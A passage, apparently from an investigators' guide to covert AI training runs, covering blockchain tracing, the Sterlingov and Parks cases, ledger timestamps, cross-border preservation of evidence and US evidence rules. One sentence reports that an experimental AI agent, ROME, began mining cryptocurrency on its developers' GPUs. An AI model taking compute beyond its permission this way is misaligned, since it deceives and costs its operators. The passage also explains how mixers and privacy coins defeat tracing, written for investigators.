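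That trick doesn't work for transaction 4, because neither output is a round number. The seller's order records would show which output was the payment if they list S1 as the payment address for 29,184 GPU-hours. Without those records, an investigator might pick the wrong output and spend weeks following the seller's money.

The ledger does not show that wallets A and B have the same owner. Wallet B could belong to a broker who sold GPU time to somebody else.

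### How grouping addresses can fail

Tracing software applies the reasoning from transaction 3 across the whole ledger. If A1 and A2 pay together once, and A2 and A7 pay together a year later, the software puts all three in one cluster. This is called co-spending, and Moss describes it as the most widely accepted way to group addresses.

The usual justification for assuming that one person controls all the coins spent in a transaction is that different people are very unlikely to share private keys. But people can fund a transaction together without sharing keys. In a CoinJoin, several users build one transaction and each signs only for their own coins. Software can often recognise a CoinJoin by its many equal outputs. A PayJoin, in which the person receiving the money also contributes coins, can look just like an ordinary payment.

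One mistake of this kind can attribute many addresses to the wrong owner because it merges whole clusters. If the software wrongly links a cluster of 500 addresses to another of 3,000, it assigns all 3,500 to the same owner.

Even a correct cluster of addresses may not identify a person. An exchange holds the keys for all its customers' coins, so its cluster identifies the company. The exchange also pools the coins it receives, and whatever leaves the pool next probably belongs to another customer, so the on-ledger trail should stop at the exchange.

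Guesses about change are weaker than co-spending, and the errors add up. If each guess is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Ledgers such as Ethereum keep a running balance for each account, so transactions produce no change and usually involve no co-spending. Examiners have to use other clues, such as two accounts sending money to the same customer's deposit address at an exchange.

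### Mixers, bridges and privacy coins

A mixer takes coins from many customers and pays each of them back in other people's coins, minus a fee. An investigator can usually see the deposit but has to guess which withdrawal belongs to it. If 40 withdrawals over the next two days fit the amount and there is no other evidence, each has a 1 in 40 chance of being the right one. Customers can make this harder by waiting longer or splitting the money.

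A bridge moves value from one ledger to another, typically by locking coins on the first and issuing tokens on the second. Many bridges write the same reference number on both ledgers, which makes the transfer easy to trace. Some swap services keep the connection in private records, and an investigator without those records has to match amounts and times, as with a mixer.

Privacy coins such as Monero hide the payment trail on the ledger itself. Under the design Monero adopted in 2022, each payment mixes the coins actually spent with 15 decoys and hides the amount and the recipient's address. Tracing back one payment gives 16 possible sources, and tracing back two gives up to 256 (16 × 16). Statistical methods can sometimes rule out some of the decoys, but they identify the source only as a probability. Investigators usually learn more from the points where somebody exchanged Monero for another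 currency.

### From an address to a person

The exchange's records are usually the most useful. They can include the customer's name, identity documents, bank account and login addresses, and the transaction identifier of every withdrawal. If the exchange is in another country, investigators may need that country's help to get the records.

The suspect's devices can fill the remaining gap. Most wallets can regenerate all their keys from a list of 12 or 24 words, called a seed phrase. If police find one on the suspect's laptop and it produces B1 and B2, they have linked the laptop to the payment for the GPUs. The phrase doesn't prove who made the payment, since anyone with a copy could have made it. Browser history, the wallet's notes and the time of the payment may help identify the payer.

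### Tracing software in court: *United States v. Sterlingov*

The leading American dispute over tracing software concerned Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running. The government's experts, Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of the tracing company Chainalysis, relied on Reactor, a Chainalysis program. According to Money Laundering News, a blog by the law firm Ballard Spahr, they used it to identify more than 900,000 addresses as Bitcoin Fog's.

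Reactor groups addresses by co-spending and by patterns of behaviour that Chainalysis has found for particular services. It also uses information from outside the ledger, such as leaked data, court documents and exchange records. Anyone with enough time can check co-spending against the public ledger, but the patterns are harder to check because Chainalysis developed them privately.

The defence called the software "junk science". The defence's expert, Jonelle Still, worked for CipherTrace, a tracing company owned by Mastercard. According to Fortune (2024), she called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and the investigation "massively incomplete" in a 41-page report. She also noted that no standards body oversees tracing companies.

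Chainalysis resisted requests for its source code and accused the defence team of harassment, Accounting Today reported. When the defence named a source-code expert, Chainalysis (2023) filed a response with a proposed order to protect the code. The court refused the defence access, according to TFTC, a Bitcoin site critical of the ruling. The government's expert wrote an extra explanation of the heuristics for the defence, but Moss barred Sterlingov himself from reading it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attorney-Eyes-Only Disclosure of Heuristics Used by Government in Analyzing Blockchain Transactions*.

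Moss admitted the evidence on 29 February 2024, after hearings in the summer of 2023.

| Defence objection | Moss's answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody has peer-reviewed Reactor | True, but academics widely accept co-spending, and methods built for one service don't suit ordinary peer review |
| Reactor has no known error rate | Chainalysis doesn't compile one, but other methods supported the results and the software tends to leave addresses out |
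| The defence can't verify the results | It received extensive information and could check the clusters against the ledger |

Much of the support for Reactor came from checks on its results. Scholl testified that exchanges' replies to subpoenas routinely confirmed its labels. He also manually traced payments that undercover agents had sent through Bitcoin Fog, and his results matched Reactor's. A cooperating defendant reviewed a set of clustered addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct.

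That is roughly one error in 1,170 addresses. At the same rate, about 770 of Bitcoin Fog's 900,000 addresses would be wrong. Those errors hardly matter for showing that the mixer was large, but they could matter a great deal to somebody whose case rests on one address. The rate comes from one person's review and could be quite different for another service.

Leaving an address out of a cluster can also cause a false accusation, so the judge's finding that Reactor is "if anything, conservative" is less reassuring than it sounds. If the software fails to label an address as an exchange's, an examiner may trace funds through the exchange's pool and end up with a stranger's coins.

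Sterlingov accepted in pretrial testimony that Reactor had correctly linked his accounts to Bitcoin Fog, but his lawyer argued that no evidence showed he had ever operated the service. A ledger can't easily settle that, because a customer and an owner can both receive coins from the same service. Prosecutors also relied on forum posts, network addresses and material found in his possession.

A jury convicted the operator of Bitcoin Fog, a cryptocurrency mixer, on 12 March 2024, and the court sentenced him to 150 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Operator of 'Bitcoin Fog' Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*). He appealed, arguing that prosecutors had not tied him to a crime in the District of Columbia and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence (Keely, 2025, *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*). The appeal court heard argument in May 2026 and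 later upheld the conviction. It found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer reliable enough (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*).

A prosecutor in an AI training case could cite the ruling but would still need to test the software on the service in question, because tracing companies have studied large mixers for years but may know very little about a small GPU seller. Investigators could copy the undercover agents' method by renting a GPU for an hour, tracing the payment by hand, and checking whether the software puts the seller's address in the right cluster.

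### Stolen computing and mined coins: the Parks case

No published prosecution seems to have combined blockchain records with evidence of a covert training run. The nearest precedent is the case of Charles Parks, a Nebraska man who obtained cloud computing by fraud and used it to mine cryptocurrency. Miners do calculations that help run a blockchain in return for new coins.

According to prosecutors, Parks defrauded two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million worth of computing between January and August 2021. He opened accounts under several names and through companies he had set up, including MultiMillionaire LLC. He persuaded the providers to raise his limits and let him pay later, and deflected their questions about unusual use and unpaid bills. He used the computing to earn just under $1 million in Ether, Litecoin and Monero, which he moved through exchanges, an online payment company,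 a marketplace for digital collectibles and bank accounts. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

Mining that costs $3.50 for every dollar earned makes sense only for somebody who doesn't intend to pay. The fraud itself would look much the same in an AI training case, with false names, a request for more GPUs and an unpaid invoice.

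Mining is easier to connect to a ledger than training is. Most miners work in a pool, which shares out the rewards, and the mining program's settings normally include the payout address. An investigator who finds those settings in a cloud account can look for the payouts on the ledger and follow them to an exchange. For Monero, the investigator has to use the pool's own records instead of the ledger. A training run produces weights, which don't appear on a payment ledger, so the ledger can usually show only what somebody paid for the computing.

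Parks's guilty plea also meant no jury had to decide whether the cloud and ledger evidence fitted together. A future defendant could contest each link.

Suspects might claim, as a cover story, that their GPUs were mining cryptocurrency rather than training a model. Such a claim could be true, since an experimental AI agent called ROME started mining on its own developers' GPUs. But a suspect who was mining should be able to name the pool and the payout address, and the payouts should match the dates and roughly match the amount of computing. If 64 GPUs ran for 19 days and nobody received any coins, the claim is hard to believe.

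### What to preserve

The ledger will probably still exist next year, so investigators should first secure the files that are not on it. When an Akash lease ends, the provider removes the containers and their storage. A participant in a training network can empty their storage at any time, and the ledger will still give its location. Investigators should also send early preservation requests to exchanges, mining pools and GPU sellers, especially small companies that may close.

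From the ledger and the tracing software, investigators should save:

- **The identifier of every relevant transaction, with the block's number and hash.** The network sometimes replaces its newest blocks, so a number alone may later refer to a different block. Investigators should wait until several more blocks have followed.
- **The raw transactions and blocks, from a node they run themselves.** A node is a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger and checks it against the network's rules. Websites that display the ledger are convenient, but they can contain errors and may add their own labels.
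- **The version and settings of the tracing software, the date of each search, and the labels it gave.** Companies update their labels as they learn more. An address that had no label in September may have one in December, and the defence can't repeat the search without knowing what changed. The notes should also give the basis for each important label, since a subpoena reply is much better evidence than a forum post.

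Many nodes delete older data to save space. Investigators may need an archive node, which keeps the full history, to look up an old lease or a past account balance. Smaller networks may have very few archive nodes, and those nodes may hold the only complete copies if the network shuts down.

A block's timestamp is also only approximate. Bitcoin nodes accept blocks dated up to two hours ahead of their own clocks, so an investigator shouldn't rely on a ten-minute gap between a payment and the start of a server.

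### Using a ledger as a timestamp

Investigators can also use a blockchain to protect their own evidence. If the university team in the earlier example writes the single hash that covers its 2,600 checkpoint files to the Bitcoin ledger on 11 September, anyone can later check that the files existed by about that time. This reveals nothing about the files, because nobody can work out their contents from the hash.

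Free services such as OpenTimestamps combine many users' hashes so that they can share one transaction. With four files, the calculation looks like this:

H12 = SHA-256(H1 followed by H2)

H34 = SHA-256(H3 followed by H4)

Root = SHA-256(H12 followed by H34)

Only the root goes on the ledger. To prove that file 3 existed, its owner needs the file, H4 and H12, from which a court's expert can recompute the root. The number of extra hashes grows slowly with the number of files. Proving one file out of 2,600 takes at most 12, because 2¹² = 4,096.

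A model's owner can date a list of planted questions the same way, without relying on a third party to keep the hash.

A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date. A suspect could write a false training log, timestamp it the same afternoon and produce a valid proof a year later. They could also timestamp ten versions of the log and show the court only the most helpful one. The file may be much older than its timestamp, and the proof doesn't show who made it or which machine it came from.

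*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vela and Pellicer, 2026) ranks ways of protecting custody records. The weakest is a plain log of who accessed the evidence. Chained hashes make changes detectable, digital signatures can show who was responsible for an entry, and a shared ledger removes the need to trust one record-keeper. Vela and Pellicer note that many proposals to keep custody records on a blockchain never get beyond a laboratory prototype, because the systems are complicated and add little.

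For most investigations, a signed hash list and a timestamp from an independent company would work nearly as well as a blockchain record. The blockchain is most useful when the defence may accuse the investigators themselves of changing the evidence, because they can't alter an existing Bitcoin block. The record can't prove that a file was unchanged before it was hashed, so investigators should write the hash to the blockchain as soon as the copy is complete.

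## How is evidence held in another country secured?

An exchange's customer records and much of the other evidence of a covert training run may be in a country where investigators have no power to demand them. The investigators then need someone to preserve the data and later someone to hand it over. Many countries let a prosecutor arrange preservation with a short form, because keeping a copy reveals nothing to the police. Handing the data over usually requires a court order, and a request that has to pass through two governments takes about ten months on average, according to a European Commission figure cited in ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out*.

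In the example case, the provider's default log loses another day of records every day, and the last entry from the run disappears after 20 December. If investigators asked only for disclosure on 5 December, they could expect an answer in October 2027, more than nine months too late. Over half of all criminal investigations now include a cross-border request for electronic evidence, according to Europol's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges*.

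### Preservation letters and the orders that follow

In the United States, a government agency can require a cloud or communications provider to preserve the data it has for 90 days under the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (18 U.S.C. § 2703), and a renewed request adds another 90. The agency needs no court order, and the request can cover a customer's files as well as records about the customer, as a slide in USENIX's *§ 2703(f) Requests to Preserve* notes. The statute mentions only one extension, so investigators shouldn't count on more than 180 days.

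To see the data, they need one of three further documents:

| Document | What the agency must show | What it reaches in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Relevance to the investigation | Name, address, login times, network addresses, services used, source of payment |
| Court order under § 2703(d) | Specific facts that make the records relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Audit logs and other records about the account |
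| Search warrant | Probable cause | Checkpoints, training code and other stored files |

The statute still lets prosecutors obtain some stored files without a warrant, but they have generally used warrants since an appeals court required one for emails in 2010.

The ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, objects to preservation letters because providers copy whole private accounts before any judge has looked at the case. Facebook received 57,000 such letters in the last six months of 2018, compared with roughly 34,000 legal demands for account information. On those figures, investigators never requested roughly 40% of what they had asked Facebook to keep, although one warrant can cover several accounts. When they did request it, they often took much longer than 90 days. A letter that names one research account, the dates of the run and the kinds of record is easier to defend, and the provider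 can act on it faster.

Under the CLOUD Act of 2018 (U.S. Code, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, § 2713), a provider must preserve and disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is outside the United States. A US cloud company therefore can't refuse a warrant just because the checkpoints are on its disks in Malaysia. But if it rents space from a Malaysian company, that company's power readings and door records are probably outside the cloud company's control, so a US warrant to the cloud company won't produce them.

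The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to make agreements with other countries that let each side's authorities send orders directly to providers in the other. ComplexDiscovery lists two, with the United Kingdom and Australia. Talks with the EU resumed in March 2023 and were still unresolved on 11 August 2026, because the United States wants separate agreements with member states under a common framework and the EU wants a single agreement for the whole Union.

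### Treaties between governments

Under Article 16 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a Council of Europe treaty with about 80 parties, each party must be able to order someone to keep stored data for up to 90 days. Article 29 lets one party ask another to use that power. The receiving country must then have the data kept for at least 60 days, which gives the requesting country time to send a formal request for the data. Once that request arrives, the data must be kept until the receiving country has decided on it. The receiving country normally can't refuse to preserve the data because the conduct is legal there, though some parties have reserved the right to do so for certain offences.

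Under Article 30, if the country that receives the request finds that a provider in another country carried the traffic, it must quickly disclose enough information to identify that provider. Without this rule, an investigator tracing weights through a relay in a third country might wait ten months to learn which company to ask next. Article 35 requires every party to run a contact point that is available at all hours.

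Neither Malaysia nor Singapore had joined the Convention by the end of 2025, so US investigators would have to ask Malaysian or Singaporean police for help informally, through Interpol or a round-the-clock network that the G7 countries set up. The police may be willing to help, but the Convention doesn't oblige them to.

Two newer treaties would speed up disclosure or extend cooperation to more countries, but neither had come into force by the end of 2025. The Convention's Second Protocol, which needs five ratifications, would let investigators ask a foreign provider directly for a subscriber's details. If they went through the other country's government instead, the provider would have 20 days to produce subscriber details and 45 days to produce traffic data. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which countries began to sign in Hanoi in October 2025, has similar preservation rules and a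 contact network, but needs 40 ratifications. Before relying on either treaty, a prosecutor should check the official list for the date of entry into force and for both countries' names.

The oldest route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to gather evidence for it. A US prosecutor drafts the request, the Justice Department sends it to the other country's central authority, and a local prosecutor or court orders the company to produce the records, which return by the same path. The process is slow, but it can be used for almost anything a local court can order, including a search of someone's home. The United States has a general mutual legal assistance treaty with Malaysia but only a narrower agreement on drug crime with Singapore. Singaporean law does, however, allow assistance without a treaty if the other country promises the same in return.

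Countries often refuse requests for evidence if the conduct would not be a crime under their own law, so the choice of charge can affect whether prosecutors get the evidence. Fraud is a crime nearly everywhere, but breaching a US licensing rule for chips may not be one in the country that holds the evidence.

### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, Regulation (EU) 2023/1543, reproduced in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, has allowed authorities in one EU country to send orders directly to a provider's representative in another. It applies in every member state except Denmark and covers cloud hosting and communications companies that offer services in the EU, wherever they store the data.

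A preservation order requires the provider to keep existing data for 60 days, and the authority can extend this by 30 days. If the authority confirms within that time that it has issued a request for the data, even a slow one through mutual legal assistance, the provider must keep the data for as long as the request takes. Under US law, by contrast, preservation can expire after 180 days, long before a ten-month treaty request is complete.

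A production order requires the provider to hand data over within ten days, or within eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life, safety or critical infrastructure. A covert training run would rarely qualify as an emergency. The safeguards depend on the kind of data:

- **Subscriber details and addresses needed to identify a user.** A prosecutor can sign the order, for any offence. The provider's host country has no chance to review it first.
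- **Other traffic data, and stored files.** A judge must sign or validate the order. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes certain computer crimes. The host country usually gets a copy and has ten days to object, for example because the conduct is not an offence there.

GPU-use figures probably count as traffic data, since the definition includes information that a provider's systems generate about the service. An investigator who wants them should therefore go to a judge at the start, because the provider may reject a prosecutor's order.

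By default, a production order goes to the customer that controls the data, not to its cloud provider. Investigators can go to the provider if approaching the customer might harm the investigation, which is likely if the customer's staff are suspects. If the provider stores the data for a public authority, only the country where that authority is located can issue the order. This could cause a problem if the customer is a public university, because the Regulation doesn't define "public authority".

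US prosecutors can't ask an EU country to use these powers for them, because the Regulation excludes proceedings that an EU country starts in order to give legal assistance to a non-EU country. A French prosecutor could order a US provider's Irish representative to produce the researcher's sign-up details only as part of a French investigation, perhaps into money laundering.

The Regulation also does not cover financial services. EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings* lists these as banking, credit, insurance, pensions, securities, investment funds, payment and investment advice. A cryptocurrency exchange could fall under several of these, so investigators should plan to use another route to obtain its records. In most of the EU, this would be a European Investigation Order, which can take up to 120 days, according to ComplexDiscovery.

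| Route | Who can use it | What it reaches | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US preservation letter | US government agencies | Existing data under a provider's control, in any country | 90 days, plus 90 |
| CLOUD Act agreement | Authorities in the US and either the UK or Australia | Data from providers in the other country | Set in the order |
| Budapest Convention preservation | Countries that have joined | Existing data in another such country | At least 60 days, then until a decision on the formal request |
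| EU preservation order | Judges and prosecutors in the EU, except Denmark | Existing data of providers that serve the EU | 60 days, plus 30; longer once a request follows |
| EU production order | The same, but only judges for files and most traffic data | The same | 10 days; 8 hours in an emergency |
| Mutual legal assistance | Prosecutors, through their governments | Whatever a local court can order | None fixed; about ten months on average |

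### The EU system's first months

MLex's *Failure to implement e-Evidence Directive prompts warnings to 22 EU countries* (2026) reported in March that the Commission had opened proceedings against 22 states for missing the February deadline for national laws that make providers name a representative to receive orders. In June, *e-Evidence Regulation* (2026), from the internet providers' association EuroISPA, said that the IT system for sending orders was unfinished and that providers in most EU countries still couldn't register their contact details. It said companies would need about 18 months to build compliant systems once they had the full specifications, and asked for a grace period. By 11 August, ComplexDiscovery had found no sign of a grace period.

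A week after the EU's e-Evidence rules began to apply, *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026) warned US providers to expect temporary channels and delays in getting connected. Authorities had begun sending orders by 25 September, while some states were still adopting their laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026). Eurojust, the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, has since opened a support office that advises on drafting orders and brings the two countries' authorities together when they disagree.

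Nobody has published figures on how many orders providers have obeyed, or how quickly. Member states must send the Commission their statistics each March, but the Commission's duty to publish an annual report starts only in August 2027. The report is due by 30 June each year, so the first may not appear until June 2028.

*Portugal Asked Google, Meta and Six Other Platforms for User Data* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) gives figures for comparison from before the new rules, taken from a Europol and Eurojust report. On average, 76% of EU countries' requests succeeded, but only 59% of Portugal's did. Portugal made five emergency requests in the year and France made 19,186, so some of the difference between countries may come from how much practice their police have.

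Temporary channels also create a risk of forgery. A provider that receives an order by ordinary email must check that it is real, which uses up part of the ten-day limit. Investigators can speed this up by including the complete certificate and an official telephone number that the provider can look up independently.

### What a company can do by itself

A company or university can preserve any data it can lawfully reach through its own account, whatever country the data is held in, and can start within minutes. In the example, the university could export the 90-day history on 5 December, probably before the provider had read a police request. SWGDE warns that a provider's export tools may return less than the provider would produce under a legal order, so the police should still send their letter.

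The university can't compel the provider, the Malaysian data centre or the exchange to keep anything. Its contract with the provider may oblige the provider to help, but a foreign host with which it has no contract can ignore the request. The university could apply to the courts in Singapore or Malaysia, which, like those in England, can order a company innocently involved in wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. An application costs money and requires evidence of the wrongdoing, and the university should ask the court to keep it secret until the company has secured the data.

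The victim organisation's staff should not use a password they find to log in to the researcher's private storage. If unauthorised access is a crime in the country where the storage is located, being the victim is no defence. The EU's new orders don't help victims much, because the Regulation lets a suspect or accused person request one but doesn't mention victims.

### When two countries' laws collide

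China has one of the strictest blocking laws. Under Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, nobody in China may give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to one million yuan, or five million if the consequences are serious. A separate law has the same rule for personal information. Neither law should affect the copies in Malaysia, because the Data Security Law's ban covers only data stored in China. If the researcher's employer kept its training logs on a server in Shanghai, investigators should look for another copy with a cloud provider or experiment tracker outside China before they spend a year waiting for permission.

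EU data-protection law is less absolute. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU unless an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty, supports it. The company may have another lawful ground for the transfer. Sending an American subpoena to a French exchange therefore risks a dispute that a treaty request would avoid.

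US law also generally forbids US providers from giving the contents of customers' communications to foreign governments, and stored training files may count as contents. The ban doesn't cover basic account records.

A provider that faces conflicting laws would normally take these steps:

1. **Preserve the data.** As Judge-Raza notes, this seldom creates the same conflict, because nobody outside the provider sees the data.
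2. **Hand over whatever no law forbids.** A French judge who asks for sign-up details and checkpoints might get the sign-up details within ten days.
3. **Object to the rest in time.** The deadline is ten days for an EU production order and 14 days for the special US procedure.
4. **Keep the data until a court decides,** and then either comply or tell the investigators to use a treaty.

If the French judge insisted on the checkpoints, the provider could object that US law forbids disclosure. It couldn't object solely because the files are in Malaysia. A French court would weigh the interest that US law protects, each country's connection to the case, the seriousness of the crime and the penalties the provider might face. It could still uphold the order, and the provider would then have to break either French or American law. If the court lifted the order, the prosecutor could have the data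 preserved and ask the US government for it.

The US procedure is narrower. A provider can use it only if the customer is neither a US person nor resident in the United States, and only if disclosure might break the law of a country with a CLOUD Act agreement. The provider in the example meets neither condition, because the customer is a US university and neither Malaysia nor Singapore has an agreement. The provider could still argue more generally that the court should respect foreign law, an argument US judges have long considered case by case.

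Secrecy rules also differ between countries. The orders that stop US providers from notifying customers cover subpoenas, court orders and warrants but not preservation letters, so investigators should read the provider's notification policy before they send a letter. In the EU, the authority that issues a production order must inform the person concerned, but can delay this to protect the investigation. If investigators in one country forget to ask for secrecy, the suspect may learn of the investigation in every country. Investigators should therefore agree on the earliest date on which any of them may notify anyone.

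### A timetable for the example case

In this case, a US university bought the computing from a US cloud provider that keeps the same 90-day history as AWS. The 64 GPUs were in a data centre that a separate company runs in Malaysia. The researcher who held the login lives in Singapore and paid with bitcoin withdrawn from a French exchange on 1 September.

The other retention periods are invented. The Malaysian company keeps network and power records for 120 days, the researcher's internet provider in Singapore keeps records of who used each IP address for 180 days, and the exchange keeps login records for 150 days. EU money-laundering rules require the exchange to keep identity and payment records for five years.

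| Evidence | Last day available without a request | Request to keep it | Lost if that request slips by 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit log at the US provider | 5–20 December, one day's entries at a time | 5 December: US preservation letter | Everything, including the shutdown on 21 September |
| Checkpoints at the US provider | Whenever the researcher deletes them | 5 December: same letter | Possibly everything |
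| Network and power records in Malaysia | 31 December–19 January | 7 December: police contacts | Records for 2–7 September |
| Exchange login in France | 29 January | 7 December: Budapest Convention contact | Nothing |
| Address records in Singapore | 1–20 March | 7 December: police contacts | Nothing |
| Exchange's identity and payment records | 2031 or later | 7 December: with the login request | Nothing |

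5 December is a Saturday, and the US letter can't wait until the following Monday because the entries for 6 and 7 September would be gone by then. The university's own export is the best safeguard if the response is slow. More than three weeks remain for the Malaysian request, but local police may need most of that time to find the right company and persuade it to cooperate, or to get a court order.

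The next deadlines come from the preservation requests themselves:

| Follow-up | Deadline | Lost if it slips by 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Formal request to France | 5 February | The exchange's login record, which would otherwise have expired on 29 January |
| US warrant and court order, or a renewed letter | 5 March | The provider's copy of the audit log, and any checkpoints the researcher has since deleted |
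| US warrant and court order after a renewal | 3 June | The same |
| Formal requests to Malaysia and Singapore | The date that local police or a local court set | Whatever the companies kept only because of the request |

The French deadline assumes the minimum 60 days. A late follow-up can therefore do more damage than a late first request. A French letter sent 30 days late, on 6 January, would still save the login record. But if the letter went out on time and the formal request arrived 30 days late, on 7 March, the exchange could already have lawfully deleted the record.

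At the average speed, a formal request to Malaysia in mid-January would produce the records in mid-November 2027. A month's delay would push that to mid-December, but no records would be lost as long as the company was still keeping them.

The data on the researcher's laptop won't be deleted automatically, but the researcher could wipe it within an hour of hearing about the case. The Singaporean police should search for the laptop before anyone contacts the researcher, and ideally before the exchange or provider sends a routine notice. The police would need grounds under Singaporean law, so US investigators should send them the invoice and the surviving log entries early.

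### Documenting custody across borders

By the time the Malaysian network records reach an American examiner, four or five organisations may have held them. Each will have its own forms, and a gap between two sets of forms is easy for a defence lawyer to find. The simplest remedy is one shared list that travels with the file:

| Time (UTC) | From | To | Hash | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2026, 03:20 | Data-centre engineer | Malaysian police | 9c41… | Original export for 2–21 September |
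| 15 November 2027, 06:00 | Malaysian police | Malaysia's central authority | 9c41… | Sealed drive |
| 16 November 2027, 01:05 | Malaysia's central authority | US Justice Department | 9c41… | Secure link; for use in this case only |
| 17 November 2027, 15:30 | US Justice Department | FBI examiner | 9c41… | Converted a copy, hash 2ad7… |

Using UTC prevents the file from seeming to arrive the day before it was sent. An official in Kuala Lumpur sends the file at 09:00 local time on 16 November, and the Justice Department receives it five minutes later, when the local time in Washington is 20:05 on 15 November.

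The last row shows why an examiner must keep the original. Converting the file to another format changes its hash, so the list should link the two hashes and name the conversion software. The list should also include any conditions on using the evidence, because a country may allow its use in only one case, and an examiner who never saw that condition could reuse the file in another.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025) limits evidence sent through the EU's new IT system to 25 megabytes. An export of audit logs might fit, but a 98 GB checkpoint is nearly 4,000 times the limit. A provider that sends a larger file another way must supply a list stating the sender and recipient, the order being answered, the time and method of sending, the file names and sizes, and at least one strong hash. Investigators outside the EU could sensibly ask for the same details.

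The provider must keep such a file available for at least 10 days and at most 45, unless the authority asks for longer, so this deadline belongs in the timetable too. The authority can also supply a key for the provider to encrypt the evidence. If it does, the list should state whether the hash is of the encrypted file or the original, because a mismatch could look like tampering.

SWGDE advises the investigator to check the provider's hashes or signatures when the data arrives, and to confirm that the provider sent everything the order covered and nothing else. If the export includes data outside the order, such as another research group's files, the investigator should stop the analysis and ask a lawyer. In a case involving several countries, the investigator should also tell the authority that issued the order, since only its order gave anyone the right to the data.

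## Will a court accept the evidence?

A US court would probably admit most of the records described so far, because computer records only have to pass an easy test to reach the jury. Expert opinions must pass a stricter test, and new methods of detecting training or tracing a model could fail it.

Suppose US prosecutors charge the researcher in the example with wire fraud for lying about what the 64 GPUs were for. One of their exhibits is this invented entry from the audit log that the university exported:

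| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 21 September 2026, 14:07:32 UTC |
| Request | Shut down eight GPU servers |
| Identity | The researcher's login |
| Network address | An address in Singapore |
| Result | Accepted |

### One log entry, step by step

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The log entry is relevant because it connects the researcher's login to the servers on the last day of the run, even though it doesn't show that anybody trained a model or lied. A judge can still exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if it is much more likely to prejudice or confuse the jury than to help it, but that is rarely true of a plain log entry.

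Next comes authentication, which means showing that the item is what the prosecutor says it is. Rule 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that this is the provider's log. The university's analyst could testify to that, or the prosecutor could use written certificates under Rule 902:

| Certificate | What it must show | Use in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 902(11), business records | Someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information, at or near the time; the business kept it in the course of regular activity; making it was regular practice | Invoices; notes by support staff |
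| 902(13), output of an electronic system | The system produces an accurate result | The audit log; GPU telemetry |
| 902(14), copied data | The copy matches the original, usually because the hashes match | The exported file; copies of checkpoints |

A 902(13) certificate follows the procedure for business records but, as Joseph notes in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, doesn't need the business-records foundation. For this log, it should state:

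- who the signer is and how they know the logging system
- that the system automatically records the time, identity, address and result of each request
- how the provider tests the system and keeps its clock correct, and whether any known fault affected it on 21 September
- which exported file the certificate covers, with its hash
- that the signer declares all this to be true under penalty of perjury

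The prosecutor must also give the defence written notice before trial and a fair chance to inspect the log and the certificate.

The person who signs the certification doesn't have to work for the provider. Levy and Haried, both federal prosecutors, suggest in *Practical Considerations When Using New Evidence Rule 902(13)* (2019) that an FBI agent who used to run a company's web server could certify a web server's log. They expect courts to accept a simple statement from a company such as Google about login times and addresses, but to want more detail about unfamiliar systems. Courts would probably want that detail for GPU telemetry from a small cloud provider.

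The certificate should not state that the researcher shut down the servers, because the log identifies only a login and naming the person behind it is an interpretation. Such a statement could also violate the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not use a laboratory's certificates to prove that a substance was cocaine unless the analysts were available for questioning. The Court distinguished those certificates from a clerk's certificate that a copy is correct.

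Levy and Haried think prosecutors can safely show jurors a certificate that merely repeats the wording of Rule 902(13). Showing them one that explains how the signer collected the evidence is riskier. A sensible solution is to use the detailed certificate to get the judge's ruling before trial, then call a witness to explain the log to the jury. The defence can still argue to the jury that the log is false.

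### Is a log hearsay?

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that someone offers to prove that what it says is true. The federal rules define a statement as a person's assertion, so an entry that a machine generates automatically is not hearsay. Levy and Haried quote an appeals court's question in *United States v. Moon*: "how could one cross-examine a gas chromatograph?" The prosecutor therefore doesn't need the business-records exception for the shutdown entry.

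Cloud records also contain things that people typed. If the researcher wrote in the quota request that the GPUs were for a climate model, prosecutors can use those words against the researcher, because a party's own statement isn't hearsay when the other side offers it. If a support worker wrote down what the researcher said on the phone, prosecutors also need the business-records exception to admit the note. If the provider's lawyer asked for a note after the police called, and the note concluded that "this was covert training", it would be much harder to admit, and its author should expect to testify.

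### A sample custody record

This invented record follows the exported log from the university to the examiner. All times are in UTC.

| Line | Time | Person | Action | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 December 2026, 15:10 | University analyst | Exported the log for every account and Region, without filters | 5be0… |
| 2 | 5 December, 15:40 | University analyst | Copied the file to write-once storage and checked the hash | 5be0… |
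| 3 | 19 January 2027, 16:00 | University analyst, to FBI agent | Handed over a copy on sealed drive 12 | 5be0… |
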